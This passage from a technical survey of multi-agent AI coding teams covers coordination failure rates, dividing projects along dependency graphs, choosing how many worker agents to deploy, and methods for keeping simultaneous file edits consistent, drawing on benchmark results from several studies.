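Teams lost more tests overall than single agents. With GPT-5.6 Sol, teams permanently lost 14.4 per hour, compared with 1.4 for single agents. A team does much more work in an hour, so the difference per edit is probably smaller. Two of 30 team runs and none of 38 single-agent runs ended with a program that did not build, but two cases are too few to rule out chance.

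The GPT-5.6 Sol team that rebuilt solar shows why these faults are hard to catch. The manager added a check that rejected any string followed by a line break. Every import line in Solidity has such a string, so the compiler began to reject valid programs. The manager then ran 27 tests, all of which passed because each used a one-line program. It later added a second faulty check, on symbols, and tested that with old inputs too.

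The team scored 46.0 and a single agent scored 66.4. While only the manager was writing code, the team's program stopped passing 138 tests that the single agent's final program passed. Passing them again would have added about 7 points, a third of the gap. Most of the remaining gap came from tests the team had never passed. In two other team runs, fewer tests broke permanently, but both runs still scored below the single agent.

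Lyu and colleagues gave the broken compiler to four new sessions, two with a single agent and two with a team. Each session wrote its own test programs with several lines and files, and all four found the line-break fault within 4 to 38 minutes. This new kind of input exposed the fault, which one-line programs would have missed no matter how many were run.

The same problem appeared in other team runs. In 14 of the 15 coupling breaks, the agent tested its edit, but none of its tests used an input that the program now rejected. The researchers also examined 30 intervals in which teams lost at least five tests and did not quickly recover them. In 11 of these, which contained 54 percent of the lost tests, an agent reran a large set of stored inputs and found no difference from the original program, although hidden tests were failing. The sign to look for is a sudden loss of features that the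 latest edit was not meant to change, but tests reveal it only if they include inputs for those features.

### How common each failure is

Li and colleagues classified the coordination failures in all 1,062 of their runs with workers enabled. Two people independently labelled each run, with access to the agents' full logs, the test results and the single agent's run on the same task. They found 804 failures in 650 of the runs. The table shows the most common types and two that concern gaps between workers.

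| Failure | Count | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write to the same or related files at once | 213 | 26.5% |
| Starting too many workers uses up the budget | 154 | 19.2% |
| Workers end before they finish | 128 | 15.9% |
| Agents disturb a shared environment, as in clog-cli | 54 | 6.7% |
| Nobody takes over a failed worker's job | 42 | 5.2% |
| Some of the work has no owner | 16 | 2.0% |
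| Related parts have no agreed interface | 5 | 0.6% |

Simultaneous writing is the most common type of failure, but the next two types are scheduling failures, which together make up 35 percent. Dividing the files perfectly would not have prevented them. In the seqtk run from the first section, the commands divided well, but the deadline still cut off 18 of the 20 workers. Scheduling failures would probably be rarer without such tight limits. The mix of failures also depends on the product. Simultaneous writing made up 62.9 percent of the failures in Codex, whose workers edit the same files as the manager. In Claude Code, 39.8 percent of the failures came from putting too much effort into some parallel work and leaving too little for the rest.

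The counts give every failure the same weight, whether it ruins the program or wastes a few minutes, so they do not measure damage. The table includes the overwritten `test5.rs` even though the final program passed its test. In another run, Claude Code's manager had a finished program that passed all 39 tests, but waited for an unnecessary worker until time ran out.

The 0.6 percent figure for missing interface agreements is probably too low. When two agents write to the same file, the conflict is visible in the logs, but a wrong assumption about what a function returns may go unnoticed until a test exposes it. A run that ends before the manager combines the parts may never reach that test. Some interface faults may also be counted under other labels. For instance, the two versions of `test5.rs` assumed different modules, but Li and colleagues use the case as an example of simultaneous writing.

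The failures in CooperBench differ because its agents work on separate copies and cannot overwrite each other. Many came from what one agent assumed about the other's code. In the Lua run, one missing interface caused 69 tests to fail. A low count of interface faults in the table is therefore weak evidence that they are rare, and it does not show that they are harmless.

Someone investigating a failed run can start with the timestamps. If many workers were still running at the deadline, the first thing to change is the schedule or the number of workers. If they all finished and each part worked on its own, the fault is more likely at an interface or in an edit made during integration.

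## Dividing a project so that coupled files stay together

A manager usually can't remove the dependencies in a project, but it decides which of them run between workers. CAID and Co-Coder both base that decision on a dependency graph, and a manager can follow much the same procedure without either system:

1. List the files and what each one offers to the others.
2. Draw the dependency graph and mark the strong links.
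3. Agree the shared interfaces, and add stubs for code that doesn't exist yet.
4. Give strongly coupled files to the same worker.
5. Release each file to its worker once the files it relies on are finished.

The example here is a small command-line tool that prints source code in colour. The `lexer` file splits the text into words and symbols, `parser` works out their structure, `theme` defines the colours and `render` applies them. `models` holds data types that `parser` and `render` share, and `cli` reads the user's command and calls the rest. The times and strengths are invented.

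| File | Minutes to write | Relies on (strength of link) |
|---|---|---|
| `models` | 4 | – |
| `lexer` | 8 | – |
| `parser` | 10 | `lexer` (5), `models` (1) |
| `theme` | 8 | – |
| `render` | 10 | `theme` (5), `models` (1) |
| `cli` | 4 | `parser` (1), `render` (1) |

### Listing the files and drawing the graph

In an existing repository, most of the graph can come from import statements. On Commit0, CAID's manager reads the imports and checks which files each test exercises. A new project has no imports yet, so the manager has to plan the files first. Co-Coder drafts such a plan, and a language model scores it from 1 to 10 on whether the interfaces are complete, the dependencies are correct and the types are consistent. If the average is below 7, Co-Coder revises the plan, up to three times.

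*CodeTeam* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with stricter checks. Several agents draft rival plans, and a program discards any plan that leaves a file without an owner, refers to a file that isn't in the plan, or contains circular dependencies. Another agent then chooses among the remaining plans. A check for owners might have caught the mistake in the verifiers run described earlier, where the manager didn't assign the core module to anyone.

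Errors in the graph carry over into every later step, so the manager should add by hand any links that the imports miss, such as the rounding rule in the invoice program.

### Agreeing interfaces and writing stubs

A stub is a function or class that has its final name and inputs but no working code. If `lexer` contains a stub called `tokenize(text)`, the worker on `parser` can import it and write calls to it before the real function exists. CAID's manager adds any stubs the task needs and commits them to the main version before creating the worktrees, so all workers start from the same interfaces. The manager also tells workers not to commit changes to certain shared files, such as `__init__.py`, which Python runs when a program imports a package.

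*AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates the stubs automatically from an interface that each worker declares. Calling an unfinished stub raises an error, so nobody can mistake it for working code. When the worker submits the real module, a program compares it with the declared interface without running it, and rejects it if names, inputs or types clearly differ. In one set of runs, the program rejected 16 percent of submissions. The check doesn't cover behaviour, so it would accept a `load` function that returned cents instead of euros.

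In teams that coordinated through ordinary messages instead, about 22 percent of all tokens went to rework caused by incompatible interfaces. That estimate comes from a language model's labels for the agents' logs.

Agents may need to agree on more than names and inputs. In *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), two Claude Sonnet 4 agents worked on 51 Python classes, each writing half the methods of every class. The table shows the share of tests passed as the specification became less detailed.

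| Specification | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with worked examples | 88.6 | 58.2 |
| Full descriptions without examples | 77.8 | 43.0 |
| Simplified descriptions that don't name the data structures | 66.0 | 36.5 |
| Names and inputs only | 55.8 | 24.6 |

The pair of agents lost more when the examples were removed (15 points) than when the descriptions stopped naming data structures and edge cases (6.5 points), although Chacón Sartori stresses naming the data structures. It is therefore probably worth adding an example of a call and its result to every shared interface. The single agent gained about as much from the extra detail as the pair did, so the benefit wasn't specific to teamwork.

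The experiment exaggerates the gap between one agent and two. One agent in each pair had instructions to store data in lists and the other to use dictionaries, and neither could see the code that sets up the shared data. Each agent also got every other method, with no attempt to keep related code together.

An interface agreed at the start often needs to change. In the runs with the 16 percent rejection rate, 62 percent of the tasks had a worker revise an interface that others relied on. Xue and colleagues tell their planner to leave out the structure of shared data when it is uncertain, because a wrong guess would mislead every worker who relied on it. When Wang and colleagues froze the interface descriptions after planning, so that workers never heard about later changes, the score fell by 2.1 points out of 100. That score measures how closely the program's files and code structure resemble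 those of a reference version, not whether the program works.

### Choosing which files go together

CAID's manager divides the work into at most as many groups as there are workers. It keeps strongly dependent files in one group, and files with circular dependencies must have the same owner. It normally assigns whole files, but may split a file that has far more functions to write than the others. The fall in simpy's score with eight workers, described earlier, shows the risk of splitting files. With four workers, `events.py`, `core.py`, `container.py` and `resource.py` each had a single owner, but with eight, several workers wrote functions in `events.py`.

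CAID leaves the choice of groups to the manager's judgement. Yang and colleagues instead define a cost for every possible division, and the best division is the one with the lowest cost:

T = W + αC

W is the length of the critical path in minutes. It includes the time a worker spends on its own files one after another and any time it waits for another worker's files. C is the cut weight, the total strength of the links between workers. α converts cut weight into time, so if α is 3, each unit of cut weight adds three minutes of extra reading, messages and repairs.

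In the six-file project, one worker needs 44 minutes and cuts no links, so T is 44 for any α. Now suppose two workers divide the project, with one taking `theme` and `render` and the other taking the other four files. The second worker finishes last, after 26 minutes, so W is 26. This division cuts two links, each of strength 1, from `render` to `models` and from `cli` to `render`, so C is 2. If α is 1, T is 28.

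Suppose the first worker takes `theme` and `parser` instead. The work still takes 26 minutes, because each worker has as much to do as before. But this division cuts both strong links and two of the weak ones, so C is 12 and T rises to 38. A manager that only balanced the workload would rate the two plans equally.

With three workers, the best division is `models` alone, `lexer` with `parser` and `cli`, and `theme` with `render`. W falls to 22 and C is 3. Moving `cli` to the worker on `models` would cut one more link and save no time, because `cli` can't start until `parser` is finished. Using six workers, one per file, would raise C to 14 and leave W at 22, because `lexer`, `parser` and `cli` must still be done in order.

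| Division | W | C | T if α = 1 | T if α = 5 | T if α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 44 | 0 | 44 | 44 | **44** |
| Two, with `theme` and `render` split off | 26 | 2 | 28 | **36** | 46 |
| Two, with `theme` and `parser` split off | 26 | 12 | 38 | 86 | 146 |
| Three, as described above | 22 | 3 | **25** | 37 | 52 |
| Six, one per file | 22 | 14 | 36 | 92 | 162 |

The best number of workers therefore depends on α. Three workers do as well as two when 22 + 3α = 26 + 2α, which gives α = 4. Two do as well as one when 26 + 2α = 44, which gives α = 9. Three workers are best when α is below 4, two when it is between 4 and 9, and one when it is above 9.

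Yang and colleagues do not report a value for α. A user could estimate it by running two divisions with the same W but different cut weights. If the second two-worker plan took 30 minutes longer than the first, for example, each of the 10 extra units of cut weight would have added 3 minutes. A single comparison would be unreliable because running times vary. The value of α probably also changes with the model and with how the workers communicate.

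T also measures only time, so a division with a low T could still produce a broken program. If a link looks weak but matters, as the rounding rule did, raising its strength by hand makes the formula favour divisions that keep its two files together.

### How Co-Coder finds the groups

A program could calculate T for all 203 ways to divide six files into groups. But flask has 24 files, which can be divided in about 4 × 10¹⁷ ways. That is too many to check, so Co-Coder uses a sequence of shortcuts.

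It first sets aside hubs, which are files linked to a large part of the project. If more than 40 percent of the other files rely on a file (at least five of the other eleven in a 12-file project), that file gets its own worker. The files that rely on such a hub will be split among several workers anyway, so moving the hub from one group to another hardly changes the cut weight. Putting it in a group would only delay that group's other files. Files that rely on more than 40 percent of the others, such as a main program that calls everything, all go to one worker, who does most of the late integration.

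In the six-file project, two of the other five files rely on `models`. That is exactly 40 percent, so `models` just misses the threshold. But the best plan when α is 1 gives `models` a separate worker, so a fixed threshold can miss a useful split.

Co-Coder groups the remaining files with Infomap, a method for finding communities in networks. Infomap is based on a walker who moves at random from file to file along the arrows, taking strong links more often than weak ones. From `parser`, the walker goes to `lexer` five times out of six and to `models` once. Infomap looks for the grouping that gives the shortest written record of the walk. Each group has its own short labels for its files, and different groups can reuse the same labels, so the record has to name a group only when the walker enters it. The record is shortest when the walker rarely leaves a group, so the strong links end up inside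 groups. Infomap determines the number of groups itself, and a setting makes them larger or smaller.

This can group files that don't need each other. Suppose the project had a seventh file, `preview`, that relied only on `theme`. If `theme`, `render` and `preview` formed a group, one worker would write `render` and `preview` one after the other, even though two workers could write them at the same time once `theme` was finished. Co-Coder takes such files out of the group and gives each its own worker.

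Yang and colleagues argue that taking a file out lowers T whenever α times the strength of the cut link is less than the minutes the file takes. For `render`, with a link of 5 and a writing time of 10 minutes, α would have to be below 2. But this condition isn't sufficient, because W depends on whichever chain of work ends last. Taking a file from a worker who would have finished early doesn't reduce W, and it still adds to the cut weight. The published algorithm also makes these splits without checking the condition, and it doesn't use α anywhere else. Co-Coder's division is therefore a reasonable guess at a low T, but it could be far from the lowest.

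Co-Coder split the 18 CodeProjectEval projects into small groups of files. The projects averaged 11.9 files and 6.6 groups each, and more than half of the groups contained a single file.

### Releasing files in order

Once every file has an owner, the team needs a rule for when work on each file may start. Geng and Neubig use a readiness rule:

a file is ready when every file it relies on is in the set of completed files.

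In CAID, a file is complete only after its worker has tested it and the manager has merged it into the main version. Each merge can make more files ready, and the manager then updates its list and assigns the next file. Workers whose files are not ready stay idle.

In the example with three workers, `models`, `lexer` and `theme` are ready at the start. `parser` and `render` become ready after 8 minutes, and `cli` after 18. The project takes 22 minutes, but the worker on `models` has nothing to do after the first four minutes.

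Co-Coder applies the same readiness rule to a shared list of files, so the team doesn't have to finish one layer of the graph before starting the next. If `theme` took 15 minutes instead of 8, a layer-by-layer schedule would delay `parser` until `theme` was done, even though `parser` doesn't use `theme`. Under the readiness rule, `parser` would still start after 8 minutes.

When a worker has several files ready, CodeTeam picks the one with the longest chain of other files that depend on it, and breaks ties by choosing the one that more files depend on directly. A worker who owned both `lexer` and `models` would therefore start with `models`. When Wang and colleagues used alphabetical order instead, the share of tests passed fell by 2.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

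Failing to assign an important file can do more damage. In the two CAID runs on minitorch described earlier, the manager in the better run assigned `autodiff.py`, which much of the library needs before its tests can pass. The manager in the other run assigned several other files but never that one. CAID's manager is supposed to favour files near the start of the dependency chain and files that allow tests to run early, but it can only do so if it recognises them.

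The readiness rule slows a team down. CAID merges finished work one piece at a time, which Geng and Neubig give as one reason their teams were no faster than a single agent. If every interface had a stub, a team could ignore the rule and write all the files at once. Six workers would then need only 10 minutes for the example project, plus the time to make the parts fit together.

Lin, Zhao and Shi (2026), in *Contract-Coding*, built such a system. Each worker sees a written contract that describes all the interfaces but can't see the other workers' code. On the largest of five test projects, a dungeon game, the system succeeded in 47 percent of runs. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the difficulty of integrating more than 25 coupled files without feedback along the way. On the same game, OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, succeeded in 30 percent of runs and Google's Gemini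 Studio in 63 percent. These systems differ in much more than the order of work, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the missing feedback lowered the success rate.

The choice matters less when the project is divided well. If strongly linked files are in the same group, each worker has finished code for the files its work depends on most. It needs stubs only for weaker links to other workers' files, where a wrong assumption should usually be easier to fix.

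### Results on 28 projects

Yang and colleagues tested Co-Coder on the 10 DevEval projects and the 18 CodeProjectEval projects, running each setup three times. All setups used GPT-5 mini and started from the same plan of files and interfaces. The reported times don't include testing.

| Setup | DevEval pass rate | Minutes | Cost | CodeProjectEval pass rate | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
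| One agent | 56.8% | 13.3 | $0.25 | 20.1% | 45.9 | $1.03 |
| One worker per file | 57.7% | 13.4 | $0.36 | 23.3% | 29.5 | $1.65 |
| Claude Code team | 54.1% | 8.9 | $0.23 | 16.3% | 11.3 | $0.38 |
| Co-Coder | 68.1% | 7.4 | $0.18 | 34.1% | 21.9 | $0.67 |

Giving every file its own worker raised the cost by 44 percent on DevEval and 60 percent on CodeProjectEval, for gains of 0.9 and 3.2 points. Co-Coder gained 11.3 and 14.0 points, took about half as long as the single agent, and cost 28 and 35 percent less, whereas most teams described so far cost more than a single agent. Co-Coder's workers have shorter conversations, which are cheaper to continue. That can't fully explain the savings, because conversations are also short when every file has its own worker.

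The gain on CodeProjectEval is unlikely to be due to chance. Co-Coder passed more tests than the single agent on 16 of the 18 projects, and no setup passed any tests on the other two. On DevEval, about three quarters of the gain came from two projects, hone and TextCNN. The graph for hone has only one dependency, so keeping coupled files together can hardly explain why Co-Coder passed 6 of the project's 7 tests while the single agent passed an average of 2.3.

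Parts of Co-Coder other than its file groups may have helped. Its schedule differs from that of the one-worker-per-file team. A leader also runs tests after the files are written and sends each failure to the worker who owns the faulty file, for up to ten rounds. Yang and colleagues did not test these parts separately, for example by running Co-Coder with the same number of groups but random files in each.

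A similar test of CodeTeam by Wang and colleagues gives little support for grouping files carefully. Assigning files to workers in turn lowered the score by only 0.6 points out of 100, which could easily be chance. Removing the agreed plan of files, owners and interfaces lowered it by 3.9 points, and removing the agent that tests the code and requests repairs lowered it by 4.6.

However, this score again measured resemblance to a reference program, and the plan had already fixed the files and interfaces before the files were assigned to workers. CodeTeam also gives a worker a short, separate briefing for each file, so owning two related files may have helped its workers less than it would help a worker with one continuous conversation. The test makes it doubtful that grouping matters much when the interfaces are well described and up to date, but it doesn't establish whether grouping helps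 agents produce working code.

How a team communicates can affect its results even when the files are divided the same way. Xue and colleagues compared three kinds of team on three benchmarks with five models, giving each team the same plan, the same three workers and the same assignment of files. The average pass rate was about 41 percent for the team that exchanged ordinary messages, 47 percent for a single agent, 48 percent for a worktree team modelled on CAID and 52 percent for the team with declared interfaces and shared findings.

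The single agent in the Co-Coder experiment was also weak, and a team may improve less on an agent that uses a stronger model. When Xue and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, their best team passed 68 percent of the NL2Repo tests and the single agent passed 65 percent. On Doc2Repo, a set of 50 Python projects that agents build from a specification, the team passed 70 percent and the single agent 71 percent.

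Claude Code's low scores in the table are weak evidence about the product, because Yang and colleagues ran it on GPT-5 mini instead of one of Anthropic's own models. Its results were also erratic. On bplustree, it passed an average of 56 tests, with a standard deviation of 74.

All 28 projects are in Python, which doesn't check types before a program runs. A Rust or Java compiler would report many mismatched interfaces immediately, so how a project is divided might matter less in those languages.

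Some projects can't be divided well in any language. If nearly every file relies on nearly every other, Co-Coder puts them all in one group, and a single worker writes the whole program.

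## How many agents a manager should deploy

Team size can mean the maximum number of agents that the user or product permits, the total that the manager creates during the run, or the number active at once. A manager that starts four agents, waits for them to finish and then starts four more has created eight, but never has more than four active.

A manager that is allowed to start workers may not start any. Lyu and colleagues allowed Grok 4.6 and MiniMax-M3 to delegate in Claude Code, but neither model did so on delta or solar, two hard ProgramBench programs. Opus 5.5, also allowed to delegate, did so on both and scored higher than it did alone. Nobody knows whether the other two models would have gained from delegating too. Codex forbids workers unless the prompt permits them. A "team" may therefore have been a single agent, so it helps to check the logs before judging whether the team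 was worth its cost.

### Managers that use every worker they are allowed

STORM's manager reads the repository and recommends a number of workers based on how complex it looks. Under limits of two, four and eight workers, it deployed an average of 2.0, 3.6 and 6.4. Liu and colleagues report that three simple libraries, cachetools, deprecated and wcwidth, got two workers whatever the limit. The averages for the other 13 libraries therefore work out to about 4.0 under the limit of four and 7.4 under the limit of eight. The manager could identify simple libraries, but it used nearly every worker it was allowed on the rest.

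The simple libraries needed only one agent. A single Sonnet 4.6 agent passed every test in all three for a total of $3.30, while STORM, limited to four workers, cost $7.80 for the same result. On chardet, the single Sonnet agent passed 99.7 percent of the tests for $7.00, and the team passed 22.1 percent for $18.70. A single agent also passed 99.7 percent with both Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, while the teams passed 38.8 percent with Qwen and 1.3 percent with DeepSeek. A manager that can only choose between two and eight workers can't deploy a single agent, so it can't avoid this kind of loss.

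CAID's manager can choose to deploy only one worker agent. Geng and Neubig ask it for a number between 1 and the limit, along with its reasons. However, in their prompt for later rounds, they tell the manager to focus on maximizing the use of its workers and suggest giving tasks to idle ones. A manager that follows this advice will look for work for every agent, even if the project has too few separate parts.

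That may be what happened on simpy, where the team of eight shared `events.py` and passed 44.3 percent of the tests, while the single agent passed 77.9 percent. The workers had different functions to write, but each merge changed a file that others were still editing. With only one run at each team size, the difference could be due to chance, but the shared file was visible in the plan before any worker started.

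Results on minitorch depended mainly on which files had a worker. A single agent started on `autodiff.py`, left it unfinished, and passed 17.4 percent of the tests. In the two CAID runs described earlier, the team passed about twice as many tests as the single agent when the manager assigned that file, and about half as many when it didn't. The runs differed in other assignments too, so the missing file may not explain the whole gap. But another worker is unlikely to help much if nobody is writing the file that most tests depend on.

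### How Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code choose

Li and colleagues recorded when each worker started and ended in their 1,062 runs with workers enabled. They counted a worker as active from its creation until it ended, even while it was waiting. In the table, the two worker counts are averages for hard LoopsBench tasks, the token figures cover all LoopsBench tasks, and the timings are medians over all five benchmarks. The Codex worker counts are derived from the published averages for the three products together.

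| | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers created | 3.9 | 133.7 | 67.0 |
| Most workers active at once | 2.4 | 25.5 | 37.5 |
| Tokens compared with one agent | 4.5× | 1.4× | 3.7× |
| Share of the run before the first worker starts | 4% | 22% | 26% |
| Share of the run with at least two workers active | 24% | 53% | 16% |
| Share of the run left after the last worker ends | 17% | 0% | 6% |

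The differences come partly from how each product starts workers. Codex starts one worker at a time and returns control to the manager immediately, so the manager can delegate a job before it has planned the rest. In 24 percent of all its runs, Codex created workers but never had two active at once. Claude Code's staged scripts can keep adding groups of workers, even for late reviews, so the total can grow large without a similar rise in the number active at once. Kimi Code starts the workers in a batch together, so it has more active at once even though it creates half as many.

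On LoopsBench, Codex created by far the fewest workers and had the largest gain in tests passed, so a gain doesn't require dozens of workers. This doesn't show that small teams are better, because the products use different models. Codex also had the largest increase in tokens, so the number of workers is a poor guide to token use.

In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, which used a newer model, Codex typically started 7 to 10 workers, so it does not always use small groups either.

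Managers created an average of 6.7 workers on easy tasks, 7.5 on medium ones and 15.8 on hard ones, but most of that increase comes from LoopsBench, which supplied 15 percent of the hard tasks and 63 percent of the workers on them. Without LoopsBench, the averages are 6.3 on easy tasks and 6.9 on hard ones. Claude Code showed one of the clearest increases within a single benchmark, going from 10.7 workers on easy ProgramBench programs to 31.3 on hard ones, but almost none of those runs had a working program by the deadline.

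Li and colleagues point out that a task can be hard because one central part takes a lot of work, which doesn't create more parts to assign to other agents. Difficulty may be a reason to consider a team, as Lyu and colleagues advise, but it is a poor guide to how large the team should be.

Opus 5.5 delegated selectively on ProgramBench, mostly where workers helped, but on NL2Repo it delegated on all ten tasks. Excluding the one NL2Repo task where the team left out helper code, the average score was nearly the same with workers (94.5) as without (94.0).

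### Twenty workers and no time to integrate

The seqtk run from the first section is the clearest case of a manager starting a large batch too late. Kimi Code's manager assumed each of its 20 workers could run for two hours, although only 22.5 minutes remained. It made no further tool calls after launching the batch. Two workers reported back, about 5 and 9 minutes after starting. Five others had written source files by the deadline but had not reported finishing. The program built, but some commands were missing, including `seq`, so a test that called it got an "unrecognized command" error.

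Li and colleagues consider the delegation reasonable but think the manager waited too long. A smaller team might not have done better, because each worker would have had more commands to write. If the manager had stopped waiting ten minutes before the deadline, it could have tested the finished commands and perhaps written some of the missing ones.

Large groups can work when the manager has time to use their results. In a Kimi Code run that rebuilt the Python library justext, eight workers handled supporting files and checks while the manager wrote the main algorithm. The team finished in 468 seconds, compared with 734 for a single agent, and both passed every test.

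One worker can also be enough. When Codex rebuilt the game environment Halite, the manager and one worker each wrote a complete version, and the manager combined the worker's map code with its own code for handling the game's messages. The combined program passed 292 of 391 tests, while the single agent's program didn't build. Li and colleagues chose both cases from runs where workers helped, so neither shows what usually happens.

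### Managers trained to delegate

CAID's manager follows a prompt to decide how to delegate, and Geng and Neubig suggest training managers instead. Moonshot AI has done this for its model Kimi K2.5 using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes Moonshot's method, in which creating a worker is one of the actions the manager can take. Training uses a measure called critical steps to distinguish real parallel progress from activity that only looks parallel, and to penalize the latter. The tailspin run described earlier is an example of such activity, since all the workers investigated and none wrote code.

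Moonshot reports that K2.5 can coordinate up to 100 workers over 1,500 steps, and its successor, K2.6, up to 300 workers over 4,000 steps. These team sizes don't show whether the training improved the manager's decisions. Measuring that would require running the same model on the same tasks before and after the training.

The best available comparison with other managers doesn't involve coding. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as managers on 400 tasks, including web searches, mathematics problems and long documents. All the managers chose from the same pool of worker models, and none could do the work itself. Kimi K2.5 ran the most workers at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash ran a moderate number and saved the most time.

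Kimi K2.5 ranked ninth of the ten by average score, although it came second on two of the three tasks meant to test delegation. The effect of its training is unclear, because the comparison included no untrained version of Kimi and didn't use Moonshot's own software. Still, the results show that a manager can run many workers without saving more time or getting better results.

A language model that graded each run rated combining the workers' results as most managers' weakest skill. In coding, the equivalent step is integration, so a manager that is good at starting workers may still fail to turn their code into a working program.

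The closest evidence on coding comes from Li and colleagues, who tested Kimi Code with the later model K3. It did better with workers on LoopsBench but worse with them on NL2Repo. This suggests that Kimi's managers still delegate on some tasks where they would do better alone, although the study tested the effect of workers, not of training.

As a simpler alternative to training, Gao and colleagues also added lessons from earlier runs to the manager's prompt, which improved results on several kinds of task.

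### Trying one agent first

Geng and Neubig advise against trying a single agent first and switching to a team if it fails. On PaperBench with Sonnet 4.5, running both and keeping the better result raised the score from 63.3 to 66.8, but it also raised the cost from $6.50 to $9.70 per paper.

However, their calculation includes a team run for every task, even when the single agent has already finished it. On Commit0-Lite, the user can run the tests and skip the team when the single agent has passed nearly all of them. With Sonnet 4.5, this would have avoided only three of the 16 team runs, and it would still have cost 13 percent more than using the team on every library.

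With newer models, starting with one agent looks much better. The table uses Liu and colleagues' results for each library, with at most four workers. In the last column, the team works only on libraries where the single agent passed fewer than 99 percent of the tests, and the user keeps the better of the two programs.

| Model | Libraries finished by one agent | Team on all 16 | One agent first |
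|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 82.5 for $292 | 87.3 for $279 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 6 | 70.5 for $153 | 85.6 for $147 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 | 63.2 for $97 | 75.3 for $132 |

Starting with one agent gave a higher score with all three models and cost slightly less with two of them. With Sonnet, it would have taken about 16 hours instead of 13. Part of the higher score comes from the second attempt at the unfinished libraries, and a second single-agent run might have helped as much. The method also depends on good tests, because without them the user has to judge from the program itself whether the agent has finished.

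### A procedure for choosing the number

No study has tested a complete procedure for choosing the number of workers. The steps below combine the results above with some judgement.

1. Start with one agent. Stay with it if the job is a small repair, if most of the work is in one file, or if the agent's program passes good tests. The evidence for this is fairly strong for small repairs, where workers did not help on average, and for libraries that a single agent can finish. Consider a team if the agent stops with whole modules missing, or if the user needs some modules before the rest. How much must be missing to justify the cost is a judgement.

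2. Count the groups of files that have only weak links to one another and that workers could start on now. In the six-file example, there are three. Use that as the first number of workers, and don't split a file to create a place for another one. The simpy case supports keeping files whole, but nobody has compared this way of counting with other ways of choosing a number.

3. Start no more than four workers at first. On Commit0-Lite, average scores rose from two workers to four in both experiments, but the experiments disagreed about eight. On PaperBench, more than two workers barely helped. The limit of four therefore rests on evidence, though mostly from one benchmark and two versions of Claude Sonnet. A project with many independent modules may justify more. Give the first workers the files that most tests depend on, as the minitorch runs suggest.

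4. Reserve time for integration before starting anyone. A quarter of the total is a reasonable first guess, but it is a judgement. Codex, the only product in Li and colleagues' study that solved more tasks with workers, typically had 17 percent of the run left when its last worker ended. That is an observation about one product, and other differences may explain its results.

5. Work out how long the workers have. This is the total time minus the preparation and the reserve. In the seqtk run, reserving a quarter of the 40 minutes would have left 12.5 minutes for the workers, and only two of the 20 reported back that quickly. Starting two or three workers first and timing them would have shown the manager that the full plan might not fit. It could then have assigned the most important commands first. Trying a small batch is also a judgement, but the arithmetic applies to any run with a deadline.

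6. Check for signs that the team is too large. Before the workers start, the clearest sign is a plan that gives the same file to two of them. In STORM runs with a limit of eight, more overlap of this kind went with more rejected work. During the run, look for repeated merge conflicts, for workers with nothing ready to do, and for several workers investigating while nobody writes code. Reports that are too long to use are another sign. In one Claude Code run, a script combined up to 60 findings from each investigation into a brief of 80,000 characters. The worker that received it investigated the same questions again and ran out of time before producing the required file.

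7. If these signs appear, give the next sub-tasks to fewer workers. Let the current ones finish if the deadline allows, because stopping a worker halfway can leave a part of the program that nobody completes. Early termination was one of the most common failures in Li and colleagues' runs, but they did not test whether reducing a team partway through improves the result.

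## Keeping simultaneous edits consistent

Even a careful division of the work leaves some files that several workers need to edit. The five common ways of handling these edits differ mainly in when a conflict is discovered.

| Arrangement | When a conflict becomes visible | Who repairs it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared copy, with instructions to avoid each other's files | When a test fails or a worker notices, if ever | Whoever notices, often the manager | Lost edits |
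| Locks | Before the edit, when a worker asks for a file that another holds | Nobody, since the second worker waits or does something else | Waiting |
| Worktrees merged later | At the merge for clashing lines, in later tests for anything else | In CAID, the worker whose commit conflicts | Merging and testing commits one at a time |
| One shared copy with a check at each write | When a worker tries to save an edit | The worker whose edit the system rejects | Rereading and rewriting, sometimes for no reason |
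| Documents that merge automatically | In later tests or compiler errors | In CodeCRDT, a separate agent at the end | Contradictory code that nobody flagged |

Instructions add the least overhead, but they work only if workers follow them and notice changes to code they rely on. *SWE-Touch* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2026) tested whether agents notice such changes by editing important code while an agent was working on it. When the edits conflicted with the task, the agents' solve rate on SWE-bench Verified fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points. Agents often kept the conflicting code, or replaced it without looking at the repository again.

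A lock reserves a file for one worker, so others may have to wait, as Cursor's agents did. Two workers can also deadlock, when each holds something the other is waiting for. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested locks on ten pairs of office and server tasks designed to conflict. Runs averaged 0.81 deadlocks, and the two agents finished only 1.04 times as fast as they would have by taking turns. The agents locked everything they read as well as everything they changed. A coding team that locked only the files it edits would probably wait less, but its workers could rely on outdated code.

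CoAgent's method lets both agents continue and notifies an agent when something it has read changes. The agent then decides whether to revise its work. This was 1.4 times as fast as taking turns but used 15 percent more tokens. In 5 of 100 runs, an agent misjudged a notification and the result was wrong.

Agents can also claim work in advance. In Sarkar (2026), *Before the Pull Request*, a shared log of claims cut the share of duplicated work from 78 percent to zero. In Nikolaev (2026), *Claim Plane*, agents declared their planned edits on six CooperBench pairs. All six passed, compared with two when agents worked in parallel without claims, but the claims overlapped so much that the agents always had to take turns. Agents that took turns without claims passed four, so the extra two passes with claims may be chance.

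In CAID, a worker whose commit causes a merge conflict copies the latest main version into its worktree, resolves the conflict and submits again. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) calls worktrees the safest default for simultaneous changes and recommends running tests before and after each merge. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) warns that agents in separate worktrees still share ports, databases and other services unless someone separates those too.

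### How STORM checks each write

In STORM, all workers edit one copy of the project through a file editor that checks every change:

1. Each file has a version number, which starts at 1 and rises by 1 with every accepted edit.
2. When a worker reads a file, STORM records which version it has seen.
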